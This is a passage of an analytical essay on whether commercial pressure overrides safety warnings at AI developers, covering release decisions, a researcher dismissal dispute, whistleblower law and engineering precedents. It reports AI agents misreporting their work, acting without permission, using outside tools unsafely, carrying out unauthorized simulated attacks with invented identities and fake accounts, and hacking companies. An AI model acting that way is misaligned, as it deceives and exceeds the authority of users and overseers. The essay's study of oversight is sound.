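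Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It also said it had a defined process for such changes, which needed the board's approval. The company was cautious in another respect, applying the stricter protections before it was sure that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Still, it had dropped a condition on release before it could delay a product, and didn't clearly disclose this in the main list of changes on its website.

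In February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Obsolete's author that voluntary rules work for a time, but competitive pressures take over as companies get close to human-level AI. This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it is useful because the researcher worked under such rules and said this before most of the disputed releases.

### A rule that depends on rivals

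Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's April 2025 framework singled out an exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By including the exception, OpenAI comes close to admitting in writing that one company's low standards can affect another's.

The invented example can show when such a rule makes sense. Suppose a rival has already released an equally dangerous model that anyone intent on misuse can now use. Releasing the second model might then add only $10 million to the expected harm instead of $50 million. Since the gains are $40 million, the release would leave people better off overall, and holding it back would mostly hurt the careful company's customers.

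If the second model added $45 million, the release would still be a mistake. The figure could be $45 million rather than $10 million if the rival's model was harder to use, was available to fewer people, or lacked one important ability. The company would have to judge these things while it was losing customers to the rival, when it would most want the figure to be $10 million.

The conditions OpenAI attached to the exception limit the company's ability to invoke it openly. They do less to prevent competition from influencing ordinary release decisions in subtler ways. A company can keep its written requirements but accept weaker evidence that they have been met.

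Anthropic blocks a wide range of biological requests, including many harmless ones. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted in October 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that competitors sometimes win business by advertising more permissive models, and that biologists joke about Anthropic's filters. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway. This suggests that customers do put pressure on companies to loosen limits, and that a company can resist it, at least while the lost sales are a modest part of its business.

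### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first. The company had expected to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

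GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done during a task. It was also more likely to carry on without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

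Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in how agents handle obstacles. An agent that stops at every obstacle is lazy, while one that pushes through them all may go beyond what its user authorized. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

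OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra 6.1 counts against the view that commercial pressure always wins. The company announced it a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI held back the flagship model partly because of deception, which fits the rule it adopted after the GPT-4o update. In May 2025 the company wrote that it had mostly used its deception tests to track progress rather than to block launches.

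Scrapping the release cost OpenAI less than it may appear, however. The company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI also planned to keep improving the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. It therefore gave up some months of sales of one product but preserved most of its investment in building it.

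GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale too. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. Jackson describes how it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. Withdrawing a model that customers already depend on would have cost OpenAI much more than cancelling its successor, so it is a harder test of the company's priorities.

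Paying customers would also have borne part of the harm from GPT-6.1 Astra's problems. A company that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to respect limits and report truthfully on its work. Through complaints and lost customers, OpenAI would have borne far more of this sort of harm than the 2% in the invented example. Its commercial interest was therefore closer to the public's than it would be with, say, a model that helped strangers attack a power grid.

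### Who made the decision

Public accounts explain much of why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but include very little about who made the decision. Beaumont (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Jain explained the decision to the press but may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had chosen would normally have made the final decision.

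OpenAI returned to the case in its November 18 post, citing the model as an example of holding back when the company needs more time to meet its standards. The post's wording about reviews is too loose to show whether the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee took part in this decision. The safety staff may have recommended against release, with the executives agreeing at once. The executives may have resisted until the committee stepped in. Or the product team may have dropped the launch itself after seeing the results.

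OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout supports leaving release decisions with executives if they accepted a warning that meant giving up a launch, but it supports giving power to a body outside management if the committee had to insist. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but said that people need a way to find out how OpenAI made it.

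### Anthropic's delay of Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them to a limited set of partners who used them to defend computer systems. Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's explanation that Anthropic waited until it had stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that the early access let many companies secure their systems first.

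Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have made much more economic sense. He estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic a large part of its lead of several months over competitors. If he is right, Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI did, because a lead is hard to recover once rivals have caught up. Harm from a wider release would also have fallen largely on outsiders, since the victims of a hacking campaign need not be Anthropic's customers.

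Anthropic had just replaced its fixed thresholds with looser public goals in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, so the delay is better evidence of what its leaders wanted than of what its rules can force a future leader to do.

Anthropic's case is also better evidence about a company that is ahead than about one that is behind. While Anthropic had the strongest model, customers who were refused access could not buy an equal one elsewhere, so it could wait for a time without losing many of them. A company in third place that delays a model may find that nobody wants it by the time it comes out. Jackson similarly thinks that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to push past safety concerns to catch up.

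The evidence about the cost of the delay comes from Amodei, who was defending the company's record around the time it filed to go public. He had an obvious interest in describing the delay as a sacrifice. Other considerations may also have forced the delay, as Mowshowitz thought they had forced several of the company's costly choices.

Amodei's broader strategy also makes it hard to separate safety from success. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development is possible and raises the standard for other companies. He says this works much better if Anthropic is among the leaders. He may be right, but by this reasoning anything that keeps the company in front can count as a contribution to safety. An executive who believes this could give way to commercial pressure and sincerely describe the decision as a safety measure.

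### When restraint also helps the company

Companies can benefit from being seen to hold back a system. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to excite investors, who would assume that a model too dangerous to sell must be very powerful. He accepted that AI executives' exaggerations have contributed to this suspicion. But he said that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had recently reacted badly to talk of safety problems. The investors' reaction is relevant because the accusation makes sense only if bad safety news raises a company's value.

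A more convincing explanation is that releasing a model OpenAI knew was less honest than the last one would have been hard to defend if anything had gone wrong. The company was under investigation for its agents' behavior, had paused training of its most capable models days earlier, and was about to send an executive to the White House.

The decision was also useful later, when Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, told British MPs that it was evidence the company was "not racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He said the model had not refused enough. Jain had spoken about authority and honesty, a somewhat different complaint, so the reasons may have been simplified in the retelling.

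Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, expanded its testing, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI began the rollout less than four weeks later. It may have used the time well, but an announced slowdown can win a company credit for caution whether or not it changes the eventual decision.

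In a more recent case, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, soon after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The timing fits a sceptic's view that Anthropic waited until it had the money, but it also fits a supporter's view that Anthropic chose the delay even though its new public shareholders could sell if they disliked it.

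When a company withholds a model partly to protect its reputation, people are just as safe from that model as if the company had acted only out of concern for safety. The motive still matters for predicting what the company will do next time. Concern for its reputation restrains a company only where outsiders would notice the harm and connect it to the company, so it does little to prevent a slightly careless release whose victims never learn which model the attacker used.

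### Why the known cases can't settle the question

Outsiders hear about a warning mainly when a company announces that it listened, or when it ignores the warning and the release fails publicly. They seldom hear about warnings that executives overruled without visible harm, and they miss many cases in which executives quietly agreed to wait. OpenAI's safety committee requested two formal delays, and the public knows about them only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit.

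Here is another invented example. At each of two companies, staff raise 100 serious warnings about planned releases over several years.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that led to a delay or cancellation | 10 | 60 |
| Delays or cancellations the company announced | 5 | 5 |
| Warnings that executives overruled | 90 | 40 |
| Overruled warnings followed by a public failure | 3 | 3 |

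If Company A overruled nine warnings in ten and Company B overruled four in ten, a newspaper reader could still see five announced refusals and three failures at each, and couldn't tell the two companies apart. Collecting more such stories wouldn't help much, because companies choose which refusals to announce, and which bad releases become scandals depends largely on luck.

Companies don't always report even serious failures promptly. KTVU notes that Google disclosed in September 2026, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry, that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Outsiders can go months without learning of a break-in, so they will rarely learn about a disagreement in a meeting.

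The GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra cases therefore show only that OpenAI has sometimes overruled a good warning and sometimes acted on one. They can't show which is more common or whether OpenAI has improved, although the change in its launch rules between the two gives some reason to hope it has.

### Records that would show it

The companies could answer the question with records that they mostly could keep already:

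- A log of every serious warning, with its date, the evidence, the decision and the reason for it. Staff should complete the entry before anyone knows how the release turned out.
- The original launch date and each later change, with the reason.
- The number of days planned for safety testing of the final version, and the number staff actually got.
- Drafts of the safety reports, which would show if someone softened a conclusion before it reached the decider.
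- The sales forecasts that the decider saw, and a list of people whose pay depended on the launch.

An investigator couldn't tell whether commercial pressure changes release decisions just from the share of warnings that executives overruled, because some warnings are wrong. The investigator would need to compare how executives responded to similarly serious warnings under different amounts of pressure. If executives usually accepted requests for two more weeks of testing, but usually refused them in the month before a conference or just after a rival's launch, the difference would be hard to explain by the quality of the warnings.

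Major releases are too rare to provide many such comparisons. Including smaller updates would help, since OpenAI made five significant updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the sycophancy post. With records from several developers, an investigator could also check whether companies that were behind their competitors overruled more warnings than those that were ahead.

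METR may be in the best position to start investigating whether commercial pressure changes release decisions, since it already has broad access to Anthropic's internal systems and can publish what it finds about the company's practices. OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could reveal some of OpenAI's records, but lawyers look for documents that help their side, so the court file would be a selective sample.

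A log could also make the problem worse if managers expected its entries to be used as evidence in court. They might ask staff to raise concerns by phone or to phrase serious warnings as questions. To reduce that risk, a company could give the full log only to its auditors and an outside evaluator, and publish simple totals each year. The evaluator could interview a random sample of testers in private and compare what they remembered with the log.

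## Whether employees who object can stay independent

Any record of how a company handles warnings depends on employees willing to give them. But the company sets those employees' pay, decides whether to promote them and controls what information they can see.

Control over information is the least visible of these pressures. A company can leave a reviewer it finds troublesome out of a meeting or move her to a project where she sees less. Her next objection then rests on weaker evidence, so executives can reject it more easily, even though no one has punished her.

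Employees have some power too. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing talented staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. This fear protects a large group of objectors better than a single one. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and the company could hardly have fired them all. But a reviewer who objects to a confidential test result usually can't gather hundreds of signatures.

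### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni studied how to monitor a model's chain of thought and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected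 leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help read the records of the attack.

Some of the researchers had used the app Signal to send Greenblatt messages set to disappear. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

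The researchers then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article and say they had no reason to leak it, because it undermined their work on limits that several companies would share. They also say that the way OpenAI dismissed them has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders.

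| Researcher | The reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
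| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had once needed the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator.

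### What remains disputed

No published evidence settles why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. The company hasn't said what information they allegedly mishandled or who received it. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally and put nothing in writing.

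Even the stated reasons for the dismissals are unclear. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was the email access, but a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But they also stop an employer from checking what someone sent.

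Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote publicly that OpenAI had punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The dismissals came close to both their criticism and the leak, so the timing alone doesn't establish why they were dismissed.

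OpenAI had tolerated much criticism from them before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is consistent with the company's claim that it accepts dissent, but also with the possibility that it tolerated opinions but not close contact with outsiders who could check those opinions.

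Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict that contact. A model's design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and even Anthropic keeps it from METR. A disclosure by a safety researcher still exposes the secret. But the most important safety concern may involve the design itself, as it did here. An employee then can't explain the danger fully without describing something the company has good reason to protect.

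To find out what happened, an investigator would need OpenAI's written policies as they stood last summer, the messages in dispute, and records of how the company treated other employees who had done similar things. If colleagues on commercial teams had discussed designs over Signal and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for these records, but outsiders don't know whether it has the power to review the dismissal of safety staff.

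According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats asked some of these questions in an October 29 letter: what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI has dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. The lawmakers also wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this from The New York Times, so Constantin's account of the warning is third-hand. If it is accurate, it is more direct evidence of commercial pressure than anything in the GPT-4o episode, and it shows that employees can speak up early without changing anything.

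Dismissals can silence other employees, whatever the company's motive. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, because employees who don't know which act got three colleagues fired will probably avoid anything that resembles it. Clear written rules would help, and the researchers asked for some. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Its later agreement with Apollo sets a rule for conversations with outside groups, though a restrictive one.

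### The exit agreements of 2024

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its exit agreements.

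That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them, because it mostly covers reports of illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

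Senators later questioned OpenAI about its agreements. A lawyer for the whistleblowers called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the effect on staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

When an agreement threatens shares an employee has already earned, outsiders can recognize the crude pressure as soon as someone publishes the document. A disputed dismissal is much harder to assess. Sayidali and colleagues describe another from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. As with the October dismissals, an outsider can't tell from the timing alone who is right.

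### Whom the law protects, and for what

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the most specific protection to AI staff. It covers employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the text on FindLaw. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not punish them for reporting it. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors, or a colleague with power to investigate.

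Outside evaluators and journalists are not on that list. If Korbak had told the attorney general that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor dangerous models, the law might well have protected him. This section would not have protected him for telling METR the same thing. It might have covered his warnings to his managers if he reasonably believed the danger met the law's threshold.

The threshold is high. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition excludes a cyberattack directed by a person, however large. An employee's concern about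 what criminals might do with a model like Astra could therefore fall outside it.

An employee who does qualify must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This shift in the burden of proof helps her because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak, according to the section of the law reproduced by FindLaw.

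SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. They must update an employee who files a report every month, and show reports and responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report are excluded from seeing it. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee should see the reports too, because he receives what the company's directors receive. But if a report concerns a launch the following week, they might not see it until after the launch.

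The main gaps in SB 53 are its lack of protection for contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, and its small fines. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators narrowed the law from earlier drafts. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, too little to deter a large developer, so the real deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

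The law gives employees no general right to refuse, either. Suppose an engineer believes a cyber test will let agents escape, and her manager tells her to restart it. SB 53 protects her if she reports the danger to the attorney general, but it doesn't say she may refuse to restart the test. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does protect employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but a dangerous test or release can be legal.

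Because SB 53 binds large developers to their published frameworks, an employee who refused to help with a release that violated her employer's framework may still have an argument for protection under the general law. No court seems to have tested this argument. Her protection would also depend on how strictly her employer had written the framework, since it would be hard to show that a release violated vague rules.

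New York's general whistleblower law goes further than California's by covering contractors and reports of serious danger to even one person. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and independent contractors nationwide, without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The European Union's AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to reports that a developer has broken the Act. That directive also protects contractors and, in some cases, relatives of the person reporting.

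All these laws mainly help someone who reveals a danger. A reviewer whose approval is needed for a release needs protection earlier, when she declines to give it. Other industries have more experience protecting that kind of refusal.

### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters for NASA's space shuttle. On January 27, 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, its engineers warned that cold could stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints. The company at first recommended against launching until the seals reached 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast was far below that.

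According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and one said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. During the break, which lasted about half an hour, a senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

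The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". The engineers had expertise and had explained a clear objection directly to that customer, NASA. Roger Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, testified that NASA wanted the engineers to prove it was unsafe, although a contractor normally had to prove that a launch was safe.

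NASA did require Thiokol's signature. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, by his own account refused to sign, so a vice president in Utah signed instead. Thiokol could veto the launch by withholding its signature, but McDonald could not veto it alone because NASA would accept the signature of a manager willing to overrule the engineers.

Also, the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still opposed it. If the engineers could have reached those officials directly, they might have saved the crew, even without any formal power to refuse the launch.

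Thiokol reduced the roles of McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified. Members of Congress objected, and the company later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Public support protected him after the disaster, when it was clear he had been right. A reviewer who blocks a release may never get such support, because the accident she feared doesn't happen.

At an AI developer, the pressure can come from inside the company. Thiokol had to persuade a separate customer to accept its safety advice, but a company that releases its own model does not. AI staff also often have less definite warnings to give than one about cold rubber. However, a reviewer at an AI company can propose a smaller release, and the company can withdraw a hosted model if something goes wrong, whereas the shuttle could not be recalled after liftoff.

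### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new airliners, doesn't have enough specialists to check everything, so it lets some employees of manufacturers make findings on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing paid them, but they were supposed to apply the FAA's standards.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures reflect perceptions, and those who answered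 may have differed from those who didn't. But the survey gave Boeing a warning almost two years before the first crash.

The committee also found that some representatives knew important facts about MCAS that the FAA didn't. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. A reporting line to a regulator therefore does little if employees hesitate to use it or don't see reporting as their job.

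In 2020, Congress made supervisors at Boeing and other large manufacturers subject to civil penalties for interfering with such representatives, and required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the work. The same law created an expert panel to examine the system. The panel's report, published in February 2024, found that Boeing had reorganized the representatives' management in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decided whom to furlough first.

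The panel's finding is relevant to AI companies that move safety reviewers to a separate department. Separation can stop a product manager from ordering a reviewer to approve something, but whoever compares the reviewer with her colleagues at the end of the year can still penalize her for refusing. The panel also found that Boeing staff hesitated to report safety concerns because the managers who might investigate them also handled performance reviews and discipline.

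Boeing's representatives had an advantage over AI safety reviewers because they applied written public standards for an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft. An AI safety reviewer applies her employer's framework, and no American agency has to approve the model before release. An AI version of Boeing's system would therefore have the same conflict of interest but no regulator able to block a release.

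### The Qualified Person in European medicine

A drug company in the European Union can't sell a batch of medicine until a named specialist, the Qualified Person, certifies it. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines for people, sets out the role. The specialist normally needs a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology, and at least two years of practical experience with an authorized manufacturer.

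The Qualified Person checks that the company made and tested each batch in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorization, the official permission to sell it. She then certifies the batch in a register that stays open to inspectors for at least five years. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice lets her rely on other people's checks if she has good reason to trust them. Until she certifies a batch, it has to stay at the factory or travel under quarantine, and it can't be supplied to patients.

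The company must give the Qualified Person the facilities she needs and tell the authorities at once if it replaces her unexpectedly. Member states must use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct to make sure she does her job, and they can suspend her while they investigate a failure. She can therefore face worse consequences for certifying carelessly than for refusing to certify.

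The directive doesn't forbid a company to dismiss a Qualified Person for refusing to release a batch. General employment and whistleblower law may help her, but her main protection is that dismissing her doesn't get the batch released. Her successor must meet the same qualifications, apply the same authorization and enter their own name in the register. The authorities will also know that the company suddenly changed its Qualified Person, and an inspector can ask why.

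This system is the closest of the three to what a safety reviewer at an AI company would need, but the reviewer would face a harder question. Regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits justify its risks. The Qualified Person certifies only that a batch matches what they approved, using a specification that sets, for example, how much active ingredient a tablet may contain. AI models have no such authorization, so someone would still have to decide whether a model's safeguards were enough.

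In medicine, she also has a clear unit to certify, the batch. A developer can change a hosted model's instructions, tools and filters several times a week, and each change might count as a new batch. If every small adjustment needed a signature, she would either delay harmless fixes or stop reading what she signed. Lawmakers would have to say which changes were large enough to need one, much as the licensing proposals require a signature only for major releases.

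### Which protections would help an AI reviewer

The cases differ mainly in what happens after someone declines to sign.

| | Thiokol | Boeing's representatives | Qualified Person | AI reviewer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work stop without a signature? | Yes, but a manager could sign | A required finding must come from the FAA or a representative | Yes, for each batch | No such rule |
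| Who outside can learn of the objection? | NASA's project managers knew, but not its top officials | The FAA, if the representative tells it | Inspectors, who also hear of a sudden replacement | The attorney general or a federal authority, if she reports |
| What protects the person's job? | Mainly public attention afterwards | Penalties for interference since 2020, with gaps on pay | Employment and whistleblower law | Protection for reports, but not for refusals |
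| Would a replacement refuse too? | The managers didn't | Uncertain, with shared standards but the same employer | Probably, where the standard is clear | Uncertain, without a shared standard |

The legal bar on release helped most, but only when the company couldn't choose a compliant signatory. Suppose one qualified reviewer in ten would approve a weak safety case. If the company can ask five reviewers independently, it has about a 41% chance of finding at least one who will sign, and with ten reviewers the chance rises to 65%. If only one in a hundred would sign, the chance with five reviewers is about 5%. A common standard and a penalty for careless approval help by reducing the share of reviewers who would sign.

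Peers can also make refusal less lonely. The Thiokol engineers agreed with one another, but the managers could decide without their signatures. An AI developer could require two reviewers with separate managers to both approve a major release. This would make it harder to pressure either reviewer, though they would be less independent than they look if both owned shares in the company.

Protection from dismissal can't be absolute, because reviewers sometimes break legitimate rules. A company should be able to dismiss someone who sells its secrets, even if she objected to a release the day before. But it could be required to show its evidence to someone outside management first, and to keep paying her while that person examines it. The reviewer would also need written reasons, since she can't answer an accusation nobody has explained to her.

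The duty to report an unexpected replacement would be among the easiest of the medicine rules to copy. A similar rule could require a developer to tell a regulator within a day whenever it dismissed or reassigned a safety reviewer, and to hand over any of the reviewer's unresolved objections. In October, this would have given an official both OpenAI's reasons and the researchers' warnings, and the official could have asked both sides for evidence without first deciding which to believe.

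## Whether "safe enough" is a technical judgement

Legal protection can help a safety reviewer keep her job after she refuses to approve a release, but she still has to decide whether the release is safe enough. People disagree about whether that is a technical judgement.

Engineers can estimate how many more people would die if a country raised its speed limit, but they have no special authority on whether faster journeys are worth those deaths. If judging whether an AI system is "safe enough" is like making that estimate, experts can do it better than anyone else, and safety reviewers or licensed professionals should have the final say. If it also involves deciding which risks are worth taking, someone accountable to the people who would bear those risks should decide.

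### Estimating a risk and accepting it

When governments judge whether something is safe enough, experts usually estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and an accountable official decides whether to accept the risk. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that federal agencies clearly distinguish these two tasks, which it called risk assessment and risk management. The committee did not think separate organizations had to carry them out. It also recognized that assessors make some choices that science can't settle, such as how to estimate the effect of small doses on people from the effect of large doses on rats.

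The division works best when someone has decided in advance how much risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Whether a new system is safe enough is then a technical judgement, which an engineer can make by calculating its failure rate, because the regulator has already set the acceptable level of risk.

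AI developers have no such number to work from. California's lawmakers decided how large a disaster must be for SB 53 to cover it, but not how likely a developer may let it become. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which combines an estimate of the remaining risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable.

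Not For Private Gain reads that framework as making the Safety Advisory Group responsible for determining both whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Experts are the right people to ask about the threshold, but their expertise only partly answers whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership, however, makes the final decision about safeguards.

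### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in his 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't leave all value judgements to other people. He reasoned that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

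Rudner argued that we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles isn't defective. The data alone can't justify this difference. We want stronger evidence about the drug because deaths matter more than faulty buckles, which is an ethical judgement, even if hardly anyone would dispute it.

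Someone who tests an AI model's safeguards is in the same position. After a week without finding a jailbreak, she can conclude that the safeguards work or keep looking. A week may be enough if a jailbreak could at worst produce an offensive joke, and far too little if it could produce instructions for a biological weapon.

### Jeffrey's reply

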